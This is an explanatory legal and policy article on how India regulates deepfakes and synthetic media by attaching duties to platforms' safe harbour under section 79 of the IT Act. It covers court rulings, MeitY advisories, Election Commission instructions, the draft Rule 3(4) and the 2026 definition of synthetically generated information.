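# Intermediary liability as a lever for governing synthetic media in India

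## Safe harbour in Indian law and the problem of deepfakes

Intermediary liability law determines when an online service is liable for what its users post. India relies on it to govern synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered by computer. Parliament has passed no statute on deepfakes. Instead, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) attaches duties to safe harbour, the protection from liability for third-party content that section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) gives to platforms and other intermediaries. A platform that neglects these duties risks losing that protection. Since 20 February 2026, the duties have included labelling realistic AI-generated media, taking technical measures against its harmful forms, and removing content within three hours of a court order or government notice.

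### Why the law turns to platforms

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, usually made with machine learning, that shows a person saying or doing something that never happened. In a reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, MeitY once described deepfakes more narrowly, as AI-powered misinformation intended to "dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" whoever receives it. That wording fits a cloned voice in a phone scam better than it fits sexual deepfakes, which can ruin a person's life even when every viewer knows they are fake. Under the 2026 amendments, the test is instead whether the material seems real, and the government portal Vikaspedia lists face-altered images, AI-generated video and voice cloning among what they may cover.

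The person who made a deepfake is the obvious one to punish but often the hardest to find. The victim sees only a file and an account name. The account may be a throwaway, its owner may live abroad, and the person who posted that copy may only have forwarded it. Police can ask the platform for account records and then ask a telecom company who held an internet address at a given hour, but copies spread in the meantime, and a conviction doesn't delete them. The platform is easier to find and can delete the clip from its own service. It also holds the records that lead to the uploader, and the 2026 amendments make use of them. Services that let people create synthetic media must warn users that unlawful use may lead to disclosure of their identity to the victim, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026).

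Officials argue for acting on platforms because it is fast. In *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), one told Business Standard that "time is of the essence", arguing that people should be able to ask a platform directly to take down a deepfake of themselves. The weakness of this approach is that a platform has little reason to defend any one user's post, since it loses almost nothing by deleting the post and may be sued for keeping it. Section 79 is meant to manage that imbalance.

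### Section 79, clause by clause

Safe harbour protects "intermediaries", which Indian Kanoon's *Section 2(1)(w) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* defines as any person who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provides any service with respect to that record. Its examples include telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. The list doesn't name social networks or AI tools, but it is open-ended. The definition applies "with respect to any particular electronic records", so the same firm can be an intermediary for a video that a user uploads and an ordinary publisher of a video that it commissions itself.

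The Lok Sabha's *Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2008* gave Section 79 its present form. Subsection (1) provides that an intermediary "shall not be liable" for third-party information, data or links that it hosts or makes available. This exemption applies "notwithstanding anything contained in any law for the time being in force", so it extends beyond the IT Act to criminal law and civil claims such as defamation. An Explanation at the end of the section, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, limits "third party information" to what an intermediary handles in its capacity as an intermediary, so the exemption does not cover a platform's own posts.

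Subsection (2) sets the conditions for safe harbour. Clause (a) covers services that only provide access to a communication system over which other people's information is transmitted or temporarily stored, as an internet provider does. Clause (b) offers an alternative for services that do more than that, provided they do not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information in it. Clause (c) requires due diligence and compliance with any guidelines the Central Government prescribes. Because "or" joins (a) and (b) while only a semicolon separates them from (c), the subsection is usually read as requiring an intermediary to satisfy (c) and either (a) or (b).

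Clause (c) makes safe harbour usable as a lever because it lets the government set new conditions by rule, without a new Act of Parliament. The rules on synthetic media rest on this clause.

Clause (b), by contrast, fits modern platforms poorly. Its drafters seem to have had in mind a service that simply transmits messages, whereas a modern feed decides which posts each person sees. It is unclear whether a recommendation algorithm "selects the receiver". In November 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that a platform whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts is "no longer just a pipeline" and should not enjoy blanket protection. Under that plan, only messaging services that leave content alone would keep safe harbour. The talks were preliminary, and sources told the newspaper that the change would need an amendment to the IT Act. The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) noted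 that MeitY was also discussing greater regulatory oversight of social media platforms.

Content moderation raises a similar problem. A platform that deletes posts might seem to be selecting information, and so to breach clause (b), even when it is doing what the government wants. According to Vikaspedia, the 2026 amendments state that removing material in compliance with the rules, including by automated means, does not breach clause (a) or (b). This gives platforms some reassurance but no guarantee, because a ministry's rule cannot change what an Act of Parliament means if a court reads the Act differently.

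Subsection (3) removes the exemption in two situations. Under clause (a), an intermediary loses it if it conspires in, abets, aids or induces the unlawful act. Under clause (b), it loses the exemption if it receives "actual knowledge", or a notice from the government or a government agency, that someone is using material to commit an unlawful act, and then fails to remove that material "expeditiously" and without spoiling the evidence.

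### What counts as knowledge: *Shreya Singhal*

Read literally, "actual knowledge" could come from anyone. If a politician's aide told a video site that a clip was defamatory, the site would then "know" and could be liable for continuing to host it. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford University cites research, some of it from India, which found that platforms of every size often comply with invalid takedown requests. According to one early study, most such requests came from businesses trying to hurt competitors.

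In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which punished sending "grossly offensive" messages with up to three years in prison, and also ruled on section 79. It held that an intermediary has actual knowledge when it knows of a court order directing it to remove the material. Companies such as Google and Facebook, the Court reasoned, receive millions of requests and cannot judge which are legitimate. The Court added that both court orders and government notices must keep to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution permits restrictions on speech. According to *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, an entry in Stanford's WILMap database, a private party's request is not enough to strip a platform of protection.

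The Court left the government's power to issue notices in place, and critics think it should have gone further. The lawyer Sai Deepak (2015) agreed that intermediaries should not have to judge content, but objected that the other half of section 79(3)(b) gives the executive the power to adjudicate. His objection has force if the worry is that someone other than a court decides what is unlawful, since a government department's notice does not remove that worry. The judgment also creates a problem for victims of deepfakes, who may need a clip removed within hours but must first go to a judge or an official.

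### Blocking under section 69A

The Court also upheld section 69A, which separately empowers the government to order intermediaries to block public access to material. The government may do so only if it finds blocking necessary or expedient to protect the sovereignty and integrity of India, the defence of India, the security of the State, friendly relations with foreign States or public order, or to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with any of these. It must record its reasons in writing.

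Those limits persuaded the judges, who called section 69A narrowly drawn, in contrast to the vague section 66A, and stressed that written reasons allow a person to challenge an order in a High Court. Under the Blocking Rules of 2009, a committee of officials examines each request, the government must make reasonable efforts to notify the person who posted the material or the intermediary, and a separate review committee checks the orders afterwards. In an emergency, the government can block first and bring the matter to the committee of officials later. The rules also require requests and the action taken on them to be kept confidential, which in practice makes it difficult for users to see the reasons they would need to challenge an order.

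Section 69A's grounds cover a forged video of an army chief announcing a retreat, but almost certainly not a sexual deepfake of a student, because they do not include privacy, decency or defamation. Most deepfakes of private people therefore fall under section 79, which refers more loosely to any "unlawful act". X Corp asked the Karnataka High Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) itself authorises removal orders without the safeguards of section 69A, in a petition that Indian Kanoon reproduces.

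### How the IT Rules grade the duties

The guidelines that section 79(2)(c) refers to are now the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules). MeitY notified them on 25 February 2021 and has amended them several times since. They replaced a shorter set from 2011, which, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, first spelled out the due diligence an intermediary must perform to claim the exemption. A separate part of the Rules, on digital news and streaming, has little to do with safe harbour.

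Rule 3 binds every intermediary, whether or not it runs a social network (SCC Online, 2026). An intermediary must publish its terms, tell users what they may not post, and run a channel for complaints. Rule 3(1)(d) implements *Shreya Singhal* by requiring the intermediary to act on a court order or on a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer. Rule 3(2)(b) departs from the judgment's general scheme by requiring removal on the complaint of the person concerned when the material shows nudity or a sexual act, or impersonates someone, including through morphed images. On paper, victims of many deepfakes therefore already have a direct route to removal, although an official told Business Standard that victims must currently go through the police or a court to get most such content removed. The official's complaint may be about how well platforms operate the direct route.

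Rule 4 adds duties for large platforms, which the Rules call "significant social media intermediaries". The threshold is five million registered users in India, which the government sets by notification and can change. Freshfields counts Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X and LinkedIn among the services above it. Each must appoint a resident grievance officer, a contact person for the police, and a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can face personal liability for lapses in due diligence. Each must also publish regular compliance reports. Rule 6 lets the government impose the same duties on a smaller service that poses a material risk of harm to matters such as public order.

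To reach the maker of content as well as the platform, Rule 4 requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. PRS Legislative Research warned that this may harm users' privacy, and WhatsApp challenged the duty in the Delhi High Court in 2021, arguing that it would break end-to-end encryption. Even where tracing works, it identifies only the first person to send a file on that service, who may not have made it.

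### The offences behind the shield

Several existing offences can apply to deepfakes. MeitY listed those under the IT Act in a reply to the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The penalties below come from the bill that the Lok Sabha passed in 2008.

| IT Act section | Conduct | Maximum on first conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 66C | Dishonest use of another person's password, signature or "unique identification feature" | 3 years and 100,000 rupees |
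| 66D | Cheating by personation through a computer or phone | 3 years and 100,000 rupees |
| 66E | Capturing, publishing or sending an image of a person's private area without consent | 3 years or 200,000 rupees, or both |
| 67 | Publishing or sending obscene material | 3 years and 500,000 rupees |
| 67A | Publishing or sending sexually explicit material | 5 years and 1,000,000 rupees |
| 67B | Making or sharing sexual material that depicts children | 5 years and 1,000,000 rupees |

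The general criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023, also covers defamation and forgery, including forgery of electronic records. According to Outlook Money, the government has also cited the code's provisions on public mischief and organised crime. The Tribune reported that the government has told Parliament that data protection law can penalise deepfakes that use personal data without consent.

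These offences fit deepfakes unevenly. Section 66D covers a scam call in a cloned voice because someone has been cheated. Section 66E assumes that a camera captured a real person's body, so a defence lawyer could argue that it does not cover a generated nude. It is unclear whether a face is a "unique identification feature" under section 66C. Sections 67 and 67A avoid these difficulties because they apply whether or not the scene took place. But they also apply regardless of consent, so they treat a sexual deepfake as an offence against decency, much as they would a consensual film, and do not address the injury to the person depicted.

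Safe harbour under section 79 protects a platform from liability for these offences and from civil claims. Losing that protection is not a crime, and section 79 sets no prison term or fine. Ignoring a blocking order is a crime, and section 69A(3) provides for up to seven years in prison for an intermediary that fails to comply. Official language tends to blur this distinction. *The Information Technology Act 2000*, from the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), lists loss of the exemption under "penalty" and concludes that the intermediary "becomes liable for the third-party information". In August 2026 the government told the Lok Sabha that intermediaries which break the rules lose their section 79 protection and become liable to prosecution, as the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *Govt Vows Clean Internet*.

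An intermediary that fails to observe the IT Rules loses its exemption from liability under Rule 7, but this does not by itself make it liable. A prosecutor must still prove each element of an offence under some other law, and a claimant must establish a civil wrong. If a platform leaves up a sexual deepfake after a court has ordered its removal, for example, the state can try to show that the platform itself published or transmitted explicit material under section 67A of the IT Act. A platform that fails to label a realistic AI video of a wedding that never took place has also breached its due diligence obligations, but it faces no charge or claim because the video breaks no other law and injures nobody.

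## Ministry advisories to platforms and AI companies

For more than two years after deepfakes became a political issue in India, MeitY dealt with them mainly through advisories. These are letters in which the ministry tells intermediaries how it reads the existing rules and what it wants them to do. They need no public consultation or parliamentary scrutiny, so the ministry can send one within days of a scandal.

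### Two letters in late 2023

In early November 2023 a short clip spread that seemed to show the actress Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift. Someone had put her face over that of Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media influencer. On 7 November MeitY announced that it had written to the large platforms, telling them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes and to remove such material within 36 hours of a report. It cited provisions already in force: the duty in Rule 3(1)(b) to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting prohibited content, the victim's complaint route in Rule 3(2)(b), and section 66D of the IT Act on cheating by personation. It added that a platform in breach could lose safe harbour under Rule 7.

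The ministry presented its first letter on deepfakes as a reminder of the law, but the letter got the 36-hour limit partly wrong. At the time, the IT Rules set that limit for court orders and government notices. Platforms had 24 hours to act on a victim's complaint about impersonation or morphed images, and 72 hours for users' complaints about most other prohibited content. But Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said that platforms had to remove misinformation within 36 hours of a report from any user or government authority.

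Delhi Police, meanwhile, pursued the person who made the clip. They opened a case under provisions including sections 66C and 66E of the IT Act, and in January 2024 arrested a man in Andhra Pradesh who, they said, ran a fan page for Mandanna and wanted more followers. The arrest took more than two months, far longer than the clip took to spread across the country.

Ministers met the platforms in late November 2023 and promised new regulations on deepfakes, but on 26 December MeitY issued another advisory instead, this time to all intermediaries. MeitY had concluded from its meetings that users didn't know what the rules forbade. It told intermediaries to explain the content prohibited by Rule 3(1)(b) in clear language when a user registers, to repeat the reminder at every login and upload, and to tell users about the criminal penalties. This went well beyond Rule 3(1)(c), which at the time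 required a reminder only once a year. The ministry said it would monitor compliance over the following weeks and amend the rules if necessary. The first draft rules on synthetic media came almost two years later, in October 2025.

### March 2024: permission to launch an AI model

The next advisory followed a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 a user posted a screenshot of Gemini's answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Gemini had replied that some experts described Modi's policies that way. Chandrasekhar said the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) and the criminal law. Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable on current events and political topics.

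On 1 March MeitY wrote to platforms again. Citing Rule 3(1)(b), it told them to ensure that AI models on their services did not let users share unlawful content, and that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" model to Indian users first had to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and label the model's output as possibly wrong. Services that let people make synthetic text, audio or video were to label it or embed a permanent identifier that could be traced to the service and to the person who made the file. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

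The permission requirement had no apparent basis in the IT Rules, which regulate how intermediaries handle users' content and contain no licensing scheme for software. MeitY also did not say what counted as under-tested, which office would decide, or how long a decision would take. Read literally, the advisory required a permit for every chatbot in India, because every large language model makes mistakes. Founders and investors in India and the United States immediately attacked the plan. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the requirement was aimed at large platforms and would not apply to start-ups, although the advisory did not make that distinction.

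MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, but kept the warning label for unreliable models, the language on bias and elections, and the embedded identifier. A Mondaq legal newsletter (2026) cites the episode as an example of why informal letters are an unstable basis for binding duties. MeitY later wrote a duty similar to the identifier requirement into the February 2026 rules, this time after consultation and with a definition of the media it covers.

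### The Election Commission's instructions to parties

The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, also sent letters, but to political parties. During the general election in spring 2024, doctored videos circulated of the home minister, Amit Shah, and the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh. A lawyers' group petitioned the Delhi High Court, which left the matter to the Commission. On 6 May the Commission told parties not to publish deepfakes and to take them down within three hours of learning of them. It also told parties to warn the member responsible and report fake accounts to the platforms.

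In January 2025, before the Delhi assembly election, the Commission asked parties to label AI-generated campaign material. On 24 October 2025, as Bihar prepared to vote, it required the label to cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. Video labels had to appear in the top band of the screen. Parties also had to name whoever was responsible for the material, keep records of what they had made and when, and avoid depicting anyone without consent in a way that could deceive voters. The Commission kept its three-hour deadline. MeitY had proposed the same 10 per cent requirement for platforms two days earlier, but later dropped it.

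The Commission relies on Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. Under the order that governs party symbols, it can also suspend or withdraw a party's recognition for defying its lawful instructions, a sanction that does not depend on safe harbour. This is a weak everyday threat because it is a drastic response to an unlabelled video. The instructions also have a narrower reach, since they cover only what parties and their representatives publish. The platform and the police are left to deal with a deepfake from an anonymous supporter.

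### Whether an advisory can bind

Section 79(2)(c) ties safe harbour to guidelines that the government may "prescribe". In Indian statutes that word normally means making rules, and section 87(3) requires the government to lay rules under the Act before both houses of Parliament. MeitY does not follow this process for advisories. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that before 2026 no rule tied compliance with an advisory to safe harbour, and platforms could contest advisories or delay compliance without a defined penalty. A commentary on Mondaq also notes that the ministry's AI advisories lacked statutory force and that it did not enforce them thoroughly.

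MeitY's advisories can still matter legally. Much of their content is already in the rules, and a platform that ignores that part breaches the rules whether or not it received an advisory. Rule 3(1)(b) also requires "reasonable efforts", and a judge deciding whether a platform had made them might consider what the ministry had told it to do. Other demands go beyond any rule, such as the reminder at every login or the permit for AI models, and a company could lawfully have refused those.

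In one advisory, quoted by LexisNexis, MeitY told platforms that failing in their due diligence "shall result in the loss of the exemption from liability". A company lawyer may doubt that ignoring an advisory has this effect, but few firms wanted to risk their legal protection in their largest or second-largest market to find out. The chief compliance officer, who can be personally liable, has an even stronger reason to comply. Most of the demands were also easy to meet. A firm could add a pop-up or a paragraph to its terms of service at little expense, and could answer a vague instruction to do better on misinformation with a polite report.

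It is hard to tell how much effect the advisories had. On 12 March 2024, between the two AI advisories, Google said it had begun to restrict the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. It was doing the same in other countries holding elections that year, so the first advisory may have prompted the change, hastened it or had no effect. When MeitY is serious about acting against a particular company, it has other means, such as the formal notice it sent X in January 2026 over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok.

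### The draft of 30 March 2026

MeitY then proposed a rule to settle the legal question. *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) contains a new Rule 3(4), which would require every intermediary to follow the ministry's advisories, clarifications, directions, guidelines, codes of practice and standard operating procedures on the duties in Part II of the IT Rules. Compliance "shall form part of the due diligence obligations of the intermediary under section 79", so a platform that ignored an advisory would breach a condition of safe harbour.

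The draft sets four conditions. Each instrument must

- be in writing,
- name the legal provision on which it rests,
- specify whom it covers and what they must do, and
- be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

Under draft Rule 3(4), an advisory must concern the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of existing requirements. On paper, MeitY could not have used the rule to enforce the permit for AI models, because the permit was not based on any existing requirement. The draft does not require the ministry to publish an advisory, consult on it, or hear the company concerned.

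MeitY wrote a procedure on non-consensual intimate images to comply with a July 2025 order of the Madras High Court. According to Digital India's *MeitY Issues Standard Operating Procedure to Curtail Dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, the procedure is meant to make the complaint route in Rule 3(2)(b) work. Under the draft change, a platform that departed from such a procedure would risk losing its safe harbour even if it had removed the image in time. This might help victims who face a different form and process on every site.

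MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and strengthen the enforceability of its directions. But a change that makes directions enforceable does more than clarify them. At a meeting with industry on 7 April, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, denied that the government was extending its authority. According to a report by the news agency ANI, carried by LatestLY (2026), he called the fear that anti-government content would be taken down "a myth" and said the government would stay within its statutory powers. Companies at the meeting asked MeitY to consolidate its many guidelines and to consult them before issuing an advisory.

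### Objections to Rule 3(4)

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected within hours. It said the new instruments "are not anchored to the rule-making powers" of the IT Act and would give MeitY "uncanalised power", an Indian legal term for discretion without statutory limits, according to ThePrint. NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026) reported that the group called the draft "digital authoritarianism" and demanded its withdrawal.

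*CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, makes two legal arguments against Rule 3(4). First, section 87 lets the government write rules that carry out the Act, but Rule 3(4) would make all future directions binding in advance, whatever they contain. Second, if an advisory works like a rule, the ministry has to lay it before Parliament, and Rule 3(4) would let it skip that step. The Bombay High Court accepted similar arguments in 2024 when it struck down an amendment that gave a government fact-checking unit the power to flag false information about the government's work. The Supreme Court has not suspended that judgment, but it has agreed to hear the government's appeal and could overturn it.

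The submission is less convincing on *Shreya Singhal*. It interprets the judgment as requiring the government to act through a "notification" in the constitutional sense, a formal type of law. But section 79(3)(b) refers only to an intermediary "being notified", which ordinarily means being told, and agencies send removal notices on that basis every day. The provision also concerns specific unlawful posts, while the draft concerns general due diligence under section 79(2)(c), where the question is whether a ministry can prescribe something without writing it into a rule.

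SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026) is as critical of secrecy as of the missing parliamentary check. It notes that the government never published its directions to install an official security app, Sanchar Saathi, on every phone, and that an advisory like the one on AI models would be binding if MeitY issued it after the rule took effect. The four conditions offer some protection, but only to a company willing to use it. A platform that thinks an advisory goes beyond the rules must either comply or refuse and wait for a court to decide, with its safe harbour in doubt until then. Users whose posts are removed might never see the advisory.

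In its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, rights groups and academics, argues that the draft "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference". It predicts that platforms will remove too much, above all speech critical of the authorities. Human Rights Watch (2026) discusses the draft alongside a rise in government blocking that year, including of satire and opposition posts, and calls for the draft's withdrawal. Both groups somewhat overstate what the text does. Rule 3(4) would add to the existing system of court orders and government notices, not replace it, and does not mention taking down individual posts. Their concern about pressure is still valid, because the safest way for a platform to comply with a broad instruction on "misinformation" is to delete more.

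### Where the draft stands

MeitY first gave the public until 14 April 2026 to comment, then extended the deadline twice. On 21 April it added to the draft rules a requirement that labels on synthetic media stay visible for the whole length of a video. Deccan Chronicle (2026) reported that this was to bring the rules into line with the ministry's recent advisories, so in this case at least MeitY was putting an advisory through ordinary rule-making. The consultation closed on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes extended consultation*, 2026).

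According to Mondaq, officials at the April meetings were considering whether to reissue past advisories after checking that they stayed within the Act and the rules, which amounts to an admission that some might not. In August an official said that MeitY might notify Rule 3(4) on its own, ahead of the more disputed provisions on news content, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). No notification appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the draft remains pending and advisories still have only the legal force of the rules they rest on.

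### From deepfakes to recommendation algorithms

Meanwhile, MeitY has kept writing to companies on subjects well beyond synthetic media. In August 2026, officials asked Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, why synthetic content that users had flagged kept resurfacing and why its systems kept recommending material that people might not want. Outlook Business (2026) reported that the government said it had not ordered a general overhaul of Meta's algorithms.

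On 10 October the ministry sent Meta an advisory asking it to review how it ranks and recommends posts, so that misleading, manipulated or out-of-context material did not gain disproportionate reach. Meta was also to add context to images of ongoing public events whose date, place or authenticity was unclear, and to avoid "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Centre asks Meta to ensure recommendation systems do not expose users* (2026). IANS's *Govt asks Meta to review Facebook and Instagram recommendation systems* (2026) reports that Meta had to act immediately and report back.

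The advisory names no incident. It came during protests in Delhi, led by the Cockroach Janta Party and opposition parties, that demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner over a revision of the voter rolls. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms To Curb Misleading Content* (2026), ministry sources told the news agency PTI that they had reports of Meta's algorithms favouring one kind of content over others, without saying which kind. Posts about a protest are likely to be among those that spread fastest while it lasts, so a platform that followed the advisory might well show people fewer of them.

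Parts of the letter do restate existing law, such as the demand, reported in CINA Radio's *Centre Advises Meta To Review Recommendation Systems To Prevent Public Disorder* (2026), that Meta assist law enforcement within the time limits of the IT Rules. A demand to limit misleading content arguably has some support in Rule 3(1)(b). But no provision in Part II of the IT Rules requires a platform to offer a balanced range of narratives. If Rule 3(4) were in force as drafted, MeitY would have to name the provision behind that demand, and Meta could fairly argue that there was none. Officials also have another argument available. They told NDTV that a platform which decides what people see is doing something "akin to publishing", which would put its safe harbour in question whether or not it followed the advisory. Apar Gupta, the founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, replied that section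 79(2)(b) is concerned with human choices, and that a recommendation system does not make one.

Other officials have also begun issuing advisories. In November, streaming services and news sites received one, apparently from the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, that covers nine subjects, including time-stamping footage and AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

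MeitY's most recent advisory, reported on 2 December 2026, asks platforms to pass government takedown notices on to the users whose posts they restrict, along with the action taken and the alleged violation (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026). It does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. Users who know the ground for a removal can challenge it, which critics of secret notices have wanted for years. But because this is an advisory and not a rule, users have no clear right to demand a notice that their platform withholds.

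## What the 2026 rules count as synthetic media and what they forbid

Unlike MeitY's advisories, the February 2026 amendments have legal force, so their wording determines which files a platform must label and which it must try to stop. Both duties depend on the definition of "synthetically generated information" (SGI) in Rule 2(1)(wa) of the IT Rules.

### The four tests

The rules define SGI as audio, visual or audio-visual information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" (SCC Online, 2026). It must also appear to be "real, authentic or true" and depict an individual or event in a way that is, or that people will probably see as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". A file must meet all these tests before either duty applies.

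The test of form covers almost any picture or sound. IndiaLaw's *IT Rules 2026 Corporate Playbook* reproduces a companion definition that includes any image, photograph, graphic, video or sound recording. The definition excludes text on its own, which MeitY confirmed in its frequently asked questions (FAQ) a day after issuing the rules. A written news report invented by a chatbot therefore needs no SGI label, although a platform must still remove it if a court orders it to.

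Computer alteration is an easy test to meet, since software processes nearly every photograph. The software does not have to be AI, because the definition is technology-neutral, as Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* points out. A face pasted in by hand with a photo editor counts as much as one swapped by a neural network. Genuine footage of an old riot with a false new caption does not seem to count, because nobody has altered the footage. MeitY lists video paired with misleading captions as a form of prohibited SGI, but the video would presumably have to be synthetic.

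An image can seem real without passing for a real person or event. A generated photograph of an empty valley may look real, but it shows no individual and, on an ordinary reading, no event. A picture of a shoe seems to fall outside the definition for the same reason, although IndiaLaw warns online marketplaces that they must deal with synthetic product images. A generated portrait of a woman who does not exist probably falls within the definition, since the text compares the image with "a natural person", not a particular one. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a condensed version of the FAQ, gives as examples of SGI a realistic virtual human speaking as a real person, a cloned voice, a lifelike reconstruction of an event, and a picture of someone at an event that never happened.

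The definition does not depend on intent, harm or consent. An advertisement that uses an actress's licensed digital double is SGI, and so is a face swap made without the victim's consent. That makes sense for a label, which tells viewers how a file was made, but a ban needs further criteria.

### The three exclusions

The definition then takes out three kinds of work, each with a limit attached.

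| Excluded work | Limit |
|---|---|
| Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription or compression | It must not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning |
| Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching material or research, including illustrative and hypothetical content | It must not produce a false document or false electronic record |
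| Use of tools solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation, description or searchability | It must not generate, alter or manipulate any material part of the original |

MeitY's examples of what does not count as synthetic media are mostly uncontroversial: cropping, brightness correction, subtitles, audio descriptions for blind viewers, and blurring faces or number plates for privacy.

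Some of these exclusions cover things the definition would not have included anyway, such as slide presentations, which do not pass for real people. The exclusion for teaching material does matter for, say, a safety film with a realistic simulated factory fire, which would otherwise meet all four tests. But that exclusion depends on why someone made the film, which a platform cannot know when a stranger uploads a ten-second clip of the fire.

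Translated subtitles are plainly outside the definition. Dubbing in the speaker's own cloned voice serves the same purpose, but the software generates an entire new soundtrack, which is hard to describe as anything but a material part of the recording.

In its FAQ, MeitY says that "not every AI-assisted creation or editing qualifies as SGI", as ThePrint reported. The ministry also warns that the FAQ is not a legal document and does not amend the rules, so a judge may find its examples helpful but does not have to follow them.

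### From the October 2025 draft to the final text

MeitY proposed the SGI rules in October 2025, citing the use of deepfakes to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit fraud, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined SGI as any information that a computer had created or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition was not limited to pictures and sound, did not require the content to depict a person or event, and had no exclusions. Read literally, it covered a job application polished by a chatbot and a machine-translated contract.

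The draft would have required services that offered tools for making SGI to label their output, at the same 10 per cent size that the Election Commission set for parties. Large platforms would have had to ask uploaders whether their material was synthetic, check the answers and label any synthetic material. The draft also stated that references in the IT Rules to unlawful "information" included SGI. The 2026 rules kept all of this in some form except the fixed label size.

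Consultation narrowed the definition considerably. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, was among the groups that proposed a rewrite (WITNESS, 2025). In *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), it called the limit to audio and visual material, the exclusion of routine editing and the end of the 10 per cent label "genuine improvements". Law firms and industry had asked for similar changes.

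One less noticed change went the other way. The draft's test was whether material "reasonably appears" authentic, and the final text dropped "reasonably". A court would probably still infer a similar standard, but the word had at least indicated that the test concerned an ordinary, sensible viewer rather than the most gullible one.

MeitY also added provisions on which it had not consulted, including the list of prohibited SGI, the warning to users that a service may disclose their identity to a victim, and the shorter removal deadlines. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the draft's duties on toolmakers applied only to services that enabled people to create or alter SGI, whereas the final rules also cover services that only let people share it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage.

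On its face, section 87 of the IT Act lets the government make rules by notification without consulting anyone, so the missing consultation is not an obvious legal defect. But it left companies ten days to comply with a list they had never seen. MeitY had to issue *Corrigenda* (2026) on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, because two passages cited only the code of criminal procedure and should also have cited the criminal code.

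### What services must try to prevent

Rule 3(3)(a)(i) requires services that let people make or share SGI to use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to stop unlawful SGI. It names four categories:

- sexual and privacy-invading material, from child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images to anything obscene, vulgar or sexually explicit
- false documents and false electronic records
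- material about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- deceptive depictions of a real person or event, which misrepresent someone's identity, voice, conduct or words, or what happened.

In its FAQ, MeitY splits the last of these into impersonation and fabricated events. Its examples of fabricated events are riots, attacks and election violence.

The rule requires services to take reasonable measures, so a service does not breach it each time a prohibited file gets through. The rule does not make creating SGI an offence, but users still face any penalties that other laws impose.

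The sexual category ranges from material few people object to stopping, such as child abuse imagery or a fake nude of a classmate, to material that SCC Online's summary calls "vulgar" or "indecent". Those two terms are much looser, and the Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about a web series, that vulgar language is not in itself obscene.

The weapons category, by contrast, is narrower than it looks. Text is not SGI, so the category excludes a chatbot's written instructions for making a bomb, and it also excludes a plain diagram. It does cover something like a lifelike video of a person assembling a device, but that is probably not the most likely way for someone to learn to make a bomb.

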